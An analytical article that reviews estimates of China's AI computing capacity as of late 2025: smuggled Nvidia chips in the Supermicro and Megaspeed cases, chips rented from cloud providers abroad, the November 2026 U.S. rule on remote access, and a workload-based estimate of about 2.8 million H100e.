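Replacing ChinaTalk's 452,000 with Epoch AI's 660,000 would raise China's overall total from 2.84 to 3.05 million H100e. Using the low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval would give totals of 2.7 and 4.0 million. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than their ratings suggest, because Nvidia won't service large clusters of them. ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can repair the chips.

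### What investigators have established

Croucher (2026) points out in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that most of the allegations behind Epoch AI's estimate were still unproven in court in November 2026. The exceptions include Hao Global's 1,776 chips, a figure that comes from a plea deal. In the Aperia case, the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further charges in July for fraud and money laundering, but there is no verdict yet.

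In the Supermicro case, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia paid $2.5 billion for Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that most of these servers went on to China, but they give a specific amount only for late April to mid-May 2025, when the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth. At the average price and mix of chips in Epoch AI's table, that is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e, a fifth of what the table attributes to the case. Prosecutors also say the defendants set up thousands of fake servers in warehouses to deceive auditors.

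On 8 October 2026 one of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed and that servers reached China, but no court has yet determined how many did.

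Supermicro itself is not a defendant. It dismissed several employees after an investigation it commissioned, which found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. Taiwan is separately investigating diverted AI servers, and Supermicro says it is cooperating, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026).

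Much less is certain about Megaspeed. The 50,000 chips in the table are the difference between two numbers Bloomberg reported. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The rest may have gone to China or been in storage. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it found. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having any Megaspeed hardware.

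Megaspeed denies diverting chips. In December 2025 it stated that reviews by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations" (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia also calls the allegations "debunked". But on 13 November 2026 the Malaysian ministry said that it had never cleared Megaspeed and was checking whether the company had re-exported chips (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). Megaspeed repeated its denial that week (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

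Neither American nor Singaporean authorities have announced a finding that Megaspeed's chips reached China. The U.S. Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), which mentions no charges against the company. Singapore's police are investigating whether servers declared as going to Malaysia went somewhere else. According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the police found insufficient evidence in February 2026 that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over the declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. The ministry also says that Supermicro, whose records the police need, has provided only limited cooperation.

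The outcome of the Megaspeed case could substantially change Epoch AI's diversion estimate, which currently assumes that about half of the 50,000 chips reached China. In the simplified calculation above, the result would fall from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100e if Megaspeed were completely cleared, or rise to about 790,000 if all 50,000 chips were proven to have gone to China. The case has such a large effect because the calculation assumes a detection rate of 25 percent, and so adds three undetected chips for every one that investigators find.

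## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1,026,000 H100e of AI chips outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the largest of the four pools, at 36 percent of the 2.84 million total, partly because Chinese companies can rent much stronger chips than they can legally import.

Zakaria, who calls the figure "the mother of all uncertainties," asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Yet the high end of ChinaTalk's range is only three times the low end for rented chips, compared with seven times for smuggled chips. If rented chips are harder to estimate than smuggled ones, their range is probably too narrow.

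### How the simulation works

ChinaTalk's Monte Carlo simulation combines three kinds of input:

1. Zakaria gives each known project of a Chinese company abroad a range of possible sizes. The most important is a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Others belong to Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. The range for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, is narrow because its chip count is public.
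2. Data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia get similar ranges, based on tender documents and other reports.
3. A multiplier, which also has a range, accounts for rentals that nobody has discovered.

Some deals with published chip counts give a sense of scale. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes deals by INF Tech and by Tencent, with Tencent paying $1.2 billion. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling, also rents chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia located about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips in its first check. The conversions below count each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e. Megaspeed's mix of chips isn't public, so the low end of its range assumes all H100s and the high end assumes all B200s.

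| Customer | Provider | Chips | H100e | Share of ChinaTalk's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data center in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 | 0.6% |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | 4% |
| Alibaba and others | Megaspeed | about 86,000 | 86,000 to 215,000 | 8 to 21% |

Together these deals account for at most a quarter of the median, even if Chinese customers rent every chip that Nvidia located. The rest must come from the Johor cluster, from other projects whose size is less certain, and from the multiplier.

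Zakaria thinks outsiders know least about the neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Chinese customers approach them persistently, but nobody knows how many neoclouds accept. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips through European neoclouds (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Such a report shows demand, but the chips don't count toward China's computing power until a customer signs a contract.

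It is also uncertain whether some chips were smuggled into China or are being rented abroad. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips turn out to have stayed in Southeast Asia, Chinese companies may be renting them there. In that case, the chips would count as rented instead of smuggled, and China's total would change much less than the smuggling estimate.

### King's bounds: 670,000 to 9 million

In May 2026 King approached the question differently, by asking how much capacity Chinese companies could possibly rent and how much journalists have confirmed. The upper bound starts with all the AI chips sold and removes those that are unavailable:

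1. Epoch AI's data show sales of about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 through 2025.
2. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves about 16 million.
3. Subtracting the chips that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American AI laboratories leaves about 11 million. This step includes data centers that opened as late as May 2026.
4. The last step sorts out the buyers in Epoch AI's "Other" category, which covers Nvidia's customers apart from the biggest cloud companies, xAI and the neocloud CoreWeave. About 9 million H100e remain.

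Chinese companies would reach 9 million only if they rented every available chip. King considers that number too large compared with what journalists have found. It is mainly useful for showing that there is enough supply for ChinaTalk's estimate to be possible, since 1,026,000 H100e is only 11 percent of the capacity for rent.

King's lower bound of about 670,000 H100e comes from deals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. It could be lower, though, because some deals may cover capacity that isn't running yet. King writes that Chinese companies are renting "or will be renting" a sizable amount in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's low end of 600,000 is slightly below King's lower bound.

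ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times King's figure for reported deals. If both started from the same deals, ChinaTalk would be assuming that reporters have found about two thirds of all rented capacity. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of 25 percent for smuggling, and applying that rate to rentals would imply 2.7 million H100e. A higher rate makes sense for rentals because they were generally legal and the customers had less to hide. ChinaTalk and King both depend heavily on press reports, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

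The choice of estimate changes China's total considerably:

| Estimate of rented chips | H100e rented | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips left out | 0 | 1.82 million | 0% |
| ChinaTalk, low end | 600,000 | 2.42 million | 25% |
| King, lower bound | 670,000 | 2.49 million | 27% |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1,026,000 | 2.84 million | 36% |
| ChinaTalk, high end | 1.8 million | 3.62 million | 50% |
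| King, upper bound | 9 million | 10.8 million | 83% |

Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate for 2024, concluded in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Their share is 52 percent in ChinaTalk's count, or 45 percent if King's lower bound replaces ChinaTalk's median for rentals.

### Can Chinese companies train large models on rented chips?

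ChinaTalk qualifies its estimate by saying that Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay before data sent from one place arrives at another. If the claim were right, more than a third of China's computing power couldn't be used to train the largest models.

Distance hardly hinders a Chinese developer from training a model in a data center abroad. The chips training the model need very fast connections to one another because they constantly exchange results, but they can all be in one data center. The developer only has to send the data and code and collect the finished model. A signal in optical fiber takes about 13 milliseconds to travel the roughly 2,600 kilometers between Johor and Shenzhen, a delay that hardly matters for either transfer.

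Latency would matter if a company tried to combine chips in Malaysia, Japan and China in a single training run. Zakaria may have meant that the rented chips can't all work together as one cluster. That is a reasonable point, since the chips are scattered over many sites, but a company could still train a large model at one of them.

Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* names the two as the most visible examples of a wider practice.

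A more serious limit is how many chips a company can rent in one place. Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists cross-border latency among the difficulties, along with small allocations, queues and less freedom to customize the system. But it says developers who can rent enough chips may well train their models without much trouble.

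A reader who commented on ChinaTalk's article made the same objection about latency and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger barrier. These restrictions would hinder companies from training abroad on their Chinese customers' conversations, but should matter less for models trained on public text. They could also discourage companies from answering Chinese users' requests in foreign data centers, since the requests may contain personal data. Chips rented abroad may therefore be better suited to training and to serving customers outside China than to serving the Chinese market.

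### Do rented chips belong in "China's compute"?

Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls from 2.84 to 1.82 million H100e. Adding up the ranges of the remaining three pools gives an interval of 1.1 to 3.0 million.

The best argument for including chips rented abroad is that Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance use them to train AI models. Many of the rentals are also long-term. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan.

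Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald points out that this makes it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. Some rented chips may be in China itself. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers there, although Moonshot disputes the documents. The chips in those servers would count as smuggled.

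However, China doesn't control the chips its companies rent in foreign data centers. The United States can restrict access to them, and American intelligence agencies may be able to learn what Chinese customers do with them. Some military uses also require having the chips at hand, and Tan gives autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions as examples. Rented chips can also be counted twice. If Oracle owns a chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents, both a list of American companies' chips and ChinaTalk's count for China include it.

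The 2.8 million figure is the better estimate of how much computing power Chinese AI companies could use at the end of 2025. If the United States cut off remote access, the amount China could keep using would be closer to 1.8 million.

Neither figure includes the computing power foreign companies use to run Chinese models. At least 16 companies based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). This helps Chinese models spread, but these companies use the chips to serve their own customers and don't rent them to DeepSeek.

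### Why renting was legal

US export rules mainly control where a chip goes. When a cloud company installs Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the export is to Malaysia, and a Chinese customer who uses them over the internet never receives a chip. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. If the data center is in the United States, there is no export. Gardizy reports in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance and other big Chinese companies used US data centers this way or tried to.

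Nvidia defended the arrangement in a statement to Wccftech, quoted in *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. It said the rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design" and that winning their business would decide the AI race.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, already had the power to attach conditions to chips bound for foreign data centers. Tan describes several possible reasons for not using that power to restrict rentals. Open access let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing and earned American companies money. It also let the government keep threatening to cut off access, a threat it could carry out only once. Critics answered that it made no sense to ban the sale of a chip while allowing Chinese companies to rent it.

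The Biden administration took some steps toward restricting rentals in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. By August 2026 BIS was studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners in early November.

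### The rule of November 2026

A new BIS rule restricting large rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Bresnick attributes the rule largely to the Megaspeed scandal.

Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced AI chips or passes them on abroad needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied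 by the number of bits in each operand.

An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. This agrees with Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), which equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100e, or about 300 B200s. INF Tech's deal is more than seven times that size, and Tencent's is about 50 times. Most of the capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate is probably in data centers above the threshold.

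Data centers that are linked to work as a unit count together, so a company can't escape the rule by spreading a customer's work over several of them. The rule also covers chips that a cloud company bought for other customers and later rents to Chinese ones. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

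BIS also extended its license requirement for advanced chips to cover exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The first three countries host much of the known Chinese activity. Days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese demand could make Malaysia the world's second-largest data center hub, after Virginia (Emont, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *How Jensen Huang Built the Backdoor Route*).

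*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that soon after the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis, which published that article, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the $80,000 per B200 in Tencent's deal, that would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100e. This is only a rough guide to scale, because contracts differ in length and much of the capacity may not exist yet.

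BIS gave no figure for how much computing power the rule affects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 H100e covers the period before the rule. How much Chinese companies can still use after February will depend on how many licenses BIS grants and how well it enforces the deadline. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and use foreign data centers for inference, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

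### Customer checks and the Remote Access Security Act

The new rule depends on what companies know about their customers. A general know-your-customer requirement would go further by making cloud companies verify who rents from them. The Biden administration proposed one in January 2024, but it was not in force when ChinaTalk called for it in April 2026. Zakaria also wants Nvidia to tell the government who uses the chips of foreign neoclouds in Southeast Asia. Such reports could replace much of the guesswork in the estimate, even if the government blocked no customers.

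A Chinese company can still evade identity checks by renting through a shell company, hiding its location or dividing its work among several providers. Tan adds that BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on physical chips, so the cloud companies would have to do most of the work. License applications under the November rule may give BIS some of the same information about large rentals, but only if the providers apply instead of dropping their Chinese customers.

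The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access. BIS could then regulate cloud services directly, including those in American data centers. The act wouldn't ban rentals by itself, since BIS would still have to write the rules. Once it did, providers would have to verify their buyers and users, and could face civil and criminal penalties for breaking the rules, according to Tan.

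The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026. On 12 November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that this bill or a similar one would move forward. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation. They note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones instead.

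## How does counting workloads lead to 2.8 million?

Corvino's estimate starts from China's AI workload, so it doesn't depend on knowing who smuggled a chip or which cloud company rented it out. The whole calculation fits in one formula:

total = (inference chips running ÷ serving utilization + training chips) ÷ whole-fleet utilization

Serving utilization is the share of deployed inference chips in use at a given moment. Whole-fleet utilization is the share in use of all the chips China has ever acquired, including those still in transit. Corvino's central values give (237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20, or about 2.8 million H100e.

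The two divisions magnify any error in the workload estimate. Each H100e of inference work adds about 9 H100e to the total, and each H100e of training chips adds 5.

### Inference

Corvino estimates that China's inference would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock:

| Workload | H100e running | Share of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using models through an API | 50,000 | 21% |
| Surveillance, military, industrial and other systems | 45,000 | 19% |
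| Recommendation systems | 30,000 | 13% |
| Casual users | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Everything else | 111,000 | 47% |
| Total | 237,000 | 100% |

An API (application programming interface) lets a company's own software send requests to a model. "Everything else" is the rest of Corvino's total. It covers regular AI use by 175 to 240 million people, foreigners' requests that run on Chinese servers, video generators such as Kling and Seedance, and scientific work. A ChinaTalk commenter doubted that China uses 33 percent more computing power for science than for producing videos for its domestic market.

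Recommendation systems decide what people see on apps such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and the shopping site Taobao. Their workload drops little overnight. Corvino notes that much of this work runs on specialized chips or on small chips outside data centers. Zakaria's supply-side count may not include those chips, in which case it would miss part of the 30,000 H100e.

Corvino has the least confidence in the estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, the military and industry. China has 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras. A chip in the camera can detect a person, but recognizing the same person across many cameras may take data center hardware. There is almost no public information about military use. If this category were twice as large, China's total would rise by about 400,000 H100e.

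### The enterprise estimate, step by step

The estimate for companies shows how Corvino converts usage into a number of chips. It starts from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which reports that nearly 200 organizations had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens, and more than 9,000 had each processed more than 10 billion. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

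1. Corvino assumes that each organization used only the minimum for its group. That gives 200 trillion tokens for the largest customers and 90 trillion for the others, or 290 trillion in total.
2. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, this takes about 363 million H100e-hours.
3. A year has 8,760 hours, so OpenAI's large customers keep about 41,000 H100e busy.
4. Corvino then adds Microsoft, which has 15 million paid seats, as well as Anthropic, Google and companies' internal systems. The final result implies that these additions come to about 84,000 H100e, for an American total of 125,000.
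5. Corvino assumes that Chinese companies use 40 percent as much as American ones, which gives 50,000 H100e.

Two thirds of the American total therefore comes from the additions, which Corvino estimated from a "vibe" of how well each company is doing compared with OpenAI. The 40 percent is also a judgment. Alibaba's cloud business reportedly had 300,000 corporate customers for its AI models in 2024, but Corvino thinks Chinese companies have automated fewer tasks and that each uses fewer tokens. ChinaTalk's range for this category is 20,000 to 70,000 H100e, which would put China's overall total between 2.5 and 3.0 million.

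Even the first step, which treats the tokens as one year's use by American companies, goes beyond what OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI wrote that the organizations "have now processed" these amounts, without saying over what period, and its customers are all over the world. Corvino's assumption therefore biases the estimate upward, while using only the minimum for each customer biases it downward.

The second error is probably much larger. OpenAI's *next phase of enterprise AI*, published a few months later, reports that the company's APIs process more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That is 7.9 quadrillion a year, or 27 times Corvino's 290 trillion. Rapid growth explains some of the difference, but at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, OpenAI's APIs alone would need 1.1 million H100e, nine times what Corvino assumes for all American companies.

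### How many tokens can a chip process in an hour?

The 1.1 million figure is high partly because 0.8 million tokens an hour, or 222 a second, is a low rate for an H100. Published rates vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports February 2026 tests of a large Chinese model. The table also includes the rates DeepSeek reported for its own service, as quoted in SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025). DeepSeek uses some chips to process requests and others to generate answers.

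| Case | Tokens per second per chip | Million tokens per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, 50 tokens a second for each user | 74 | 0.27 |
| SemiAnalysis, 30 tokens a second for each user | 116 | 0.42 |
| ChinaTalk's rate for companies | 222 | 0.8 |
| SemiAnalysis, highest rate measured | 1,376 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek, writing answers | 1,850 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, reading requests | 4,026 | 14.5 |

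A chip processes more tokens in total when it serves many users at once, but each user waits longer. DeepSeek's rates are credible because outsiders have matched them. The SGLang Team, which develops open-source software for running models, generated about 2,800 output tokens a second per H100, although with shorter requests than DeepSeek's.

The length of the request matters even more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens. They could generate only 500 million a second, 40 times fewer, if each request contained 128,000 tokens, as when an AI agent works through a large body of code.

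As a worldwide average, 0.8 million is almost certainly too low. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. At Corvino's rate, that would take 23 million H100e running continuously, more than the world's stock of roughly 20 million. Many tokens must need much less computing power, for example because small models process them. Providers also save computation by storing the results for text they have already processed, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) calls context caching.

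Corvino's figure for casual users implies a much higher rate, about 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, which is close to what DeepSeek reports. About 300 million people in this group use roughly 1,000 tokens a day each, for a quick translation or a photo filter. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour they would need 15,600 H100e, but ChinaTalk gives about 1,000. Casual requests may go to smaller models, but the article doesn't give a separate rate for them.

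The discrepancy also affects one of the article's comparisons. Corvino writes that one company using a trillion tokens a year needs more computing power than tens of millions of casual users, but the company uses only as many tokens as 2.7 million of them.

China's estimated total depends considerably on the rate used for companies. At 6.7 million tokens an hour, DeepSeek's rate for writing answers, the enterprise category shrinks from 50,000 to 6,000 H100e and the total falls to 2.4 million. At SemiAnalysis's rate of 0.27 million, the category grows to 150,000 and the total rises to 3.7 million.

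Corvino may therefore have made two large errors that nearly cancel. If OpenAI processes 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e, it would need about 72,000 H100e for its 15 billion tokens a minute, less than twice Corvino's 41,000. The Chinese figure could still be wrong, because China's share is a guess. A reader applied the rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour to a Chinese government count of 140 trillion tokens a day and got 7.3 million H100e, but that calculation has no second error to offset an error in the rate.

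### Training

Training happens in bursts, so Corvino estimates how many chip-hours it takes in a year. The estimate starts with DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training it took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, and each H800 counts as one H100e. Nearly all of that, 2.664 million hours, was pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

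Corvino raises the figure by half, to about 4.2 million hours, because Chinese labs have reasons to understate their computing power. A low number makes them look efficient and may draw less attention to how many restricted chips they use.

DeepSeek's own figure for chip hours is plausible, though. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) used to process it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so pre-training took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations, or 340 trillion per second on each chip. That is 17 percent of an H800's rated 8-bit speed, which doesn't require extraordinary efficiency. The check can't rule out under-reporting, because if the true number of hours was 50 percent higher, the chips ran at 12 percent, which is also possible.

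DeepSeek says openly that its figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. Corvino allows for those separately when scaling up from one model to the whole country:

- Five major developers (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent) each train several leading models a year, with extra hours for experiments, failed runs and refining the models with human feedback.
- Ten medium-sized laboratories and five state or military-related organizations also train models.
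- Video models, image models and simulations for self-driving cars need further hours.
- Research that doesn't lead directly to a product, such as tests of new designs, takes about 50 million hours.

The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, equivalent to 71 runs of 4.2 million hours each. DeepSeek disclosed the length of one run, but Corvino assumed the number and size of the others. If the adjustment for under-reporting is unnecessary and affects every item equally, the total for training falls by a third and China's overall total falls by about 210,000 H100e.

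Corvino then assumes that a training chip is in use for four months a year and does useful work 80 percent of that time. This comes to 2,336 hours. Dividing 298 million by 2,336 gives about 128,000 H100e for training.

The assumption that chips train for four months a year affects the estimate as much as the number of models does. If they trained for eight months, China would need only 64,000 H100e for the same work, and the overall total would be about 2.5 million. If training chips switch to inference between runs, counting separate chips for training and inference overstates how many China needs.

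### From busy chips to all chips

Even a busy inference service has idle chips. Demand drops at night, companies keep spare capacity for sudden peaks, and chips wait for data from memory. Corvino estimates serving utilization at 40 to 70 percent, based on published work and conversations with experts, and uses the midpoint, 55 percent.

1. Dividing 237,000 by 55 percent gives 431,000 H100e deployed for inference.
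2. Adding 128,000 for training gives about 558,000, which Corvino considers the fewest chips that could do China's AI work.
3. Dividing 558,000 by 20 percent gives 2.8 million.

The last division adds chips that are in transit, in new data centers still starting up, idle between training runs or held in reserve. These chips make up 80 percent of the final total. The 558,000 already includes an allowance for idle chips, so dividing again may count some of them twice.

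The published range of 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e comes from varying whole-fleet utilization between 30 and 10 percent while keeping serving utilization at 55 percent. Varying both gives a wider range:

| Serving utilization | Deployed chips, including training | Total at 10% of the fleet in use | Total at 20% | Total at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 720,000 | 7.2 million | 3.6 million | 2.4 million |
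| 55% | 558,000 | 5.6 million | 2.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 70% | 466,000 | 4.7 million | 2.3 million | 1.6 million |

Corvino warns that each percentage point of whole-fleet utilization changes the result by about 186,000 H100e. That figure is the average over the full range. Going from 20 to 21 percent lowers the total by 133,000, but going from 10 to 11 percent lowers it by about 500,000.

Some outside evidence suggests low utilization. In July 2025, four people told Reuters that China's computing centers were using around 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, according to a report in Malay Mail (2025). Local governments had backed thousands of centers, many in remote western provinces, often without checking whether anyone would buy the computing power. State investment rose tenfold in 2024, to 24.7 billion yuan, and more than 100 projects were canceled in the 18 months before the report.

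The Reuters figure is only partly comparable with Corvino's 20 percent. It covers centers that suffered from a glut, and big internet companies probably keep their chips busier. It also excludes chips rented abroad, which make up more than a third of Zakaria's count. A Chinese company that pays for foreign chips by the hour has little reason to leave 80 percent of them idle.

### Which inputs are data?

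Very few of the inputs come from published data, and Corvino adjusts most of those that do:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used by OpenAI's large customers | 290 trillion a year | OpenAI's disclosure, with the period and country assumed |
| Tokens per H100e-hour | 0.8 million | Assumption |
| Use by other American companies' customers | about 84,000 H100e | Guess |
| Chinese companies' use compared with American | 40% | Guess |
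| Casual users | 300 million | Guess, below an official count of 602 million people who have ever used generative AI |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 H100e | Guess |
| Surveillance, military, industry and other | 45,000 H100e | Guess |
| Training of DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million hours | DeepSeek's disclosure |
| Adjustment for under-reporting | 1.5 | Guess |
| All training in China | 298 million hours a year | Guesses about the number and size of training runs |
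| Use of training chips | 4 months a year at 80% | Assumption |
| Serving utilization | 55% | Judgment based on published work and conversations |
| Whole-fleet utilization | 20% | Judgment based on conversations and commonly proposed values |

A survey of how many chips in Chinese data centers are switched on and working would therefore improve the estimate much more than further disclosure by OpenAI or DeepSeek, which would help only a little.

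### Scenarios for the end of 2026

Corvino also calculates how many chips China would need by the end of 2026 if its inference grew by a factor of 2, 5 or 10. The middle scenario follows the growth in worldwide token use, which Corvino puts at about fivefold a year. Corvino keeps training at 128,000 H100e in all three scenarios because he doesn't know whether training will need more or less computing power.

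| Growth in inference | Deployed for inference | With training added | Total at 20% of the fleet in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 862,000 | 989,000 | about 5 million |
| 5-fold | 2.15 million | 2.28 million | about 11 million |
| 10-fold | 4.31 million | 4.44 million | about 22 million |

Corvino doubts that China will reach 22 million, which would exceed the world's stock at the end of 2025. Even the lowest scenario requires about 2.2 million more H100e in a year. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, two fifths of that amount.

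The scenarios overstate the need for chips because they keep whole-fleet utilization at 20 percent. When demand grows, companies can first use idle chips. With the original 2.8 million H100e, China could handle twice as much inference by raising utilization to 35 percent. Five times as much would require 82 percent, which is hardly realistic, and ten times as much would be impossible without more chips.

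They also assume that each token always takes the same amount of computing power. Better software and smaller models reduce that amount, while agents that read long documents increase it.

Token use has grown faster than Corvino's middle scenario assumes. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that it was growing about tenfold a year worldwide, while the capacity to serve a model of a given size was growing only 3.4-fold. It expects providers to respond to a shortage by charging more for the best models and moving everyday users to smaller ones. This may already be happening in China, where Moonshot raised the API price of its Kimi K2.6 model by 58 percent on the day of its release, according to a reader's comment at ChinaTalk. If chips are scarce, higher prices will slow the growth in use, and China's stock won't grow as fast as the demand in these scenarios.

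## Does the agreement between the two estimates confirm the number?

The agreement is only weak evidence that 2.8 million H100e is right, even though Zakaria and Corvino worked separately with different data. Corvino's calculation seems to allow for idle chips twice. Allowing for them once gives about 1.4 million H100e, half of Zakaria's count.

ChinaTalk's argument depends on the two methods being independent. The chip count relies on assumptions about smuggling and the workload estimate on assumptions about how much Chinese companies use AI, so a mistake in one set of assumptions doesn't affect the other estimate. To agree on a wrong total, both estimates would have to be off by about the same amount. Zakaria writes in ChinaTalk that the convergence suggests "we may be on the right track", but Corvino warns that two errors may have canceled out.

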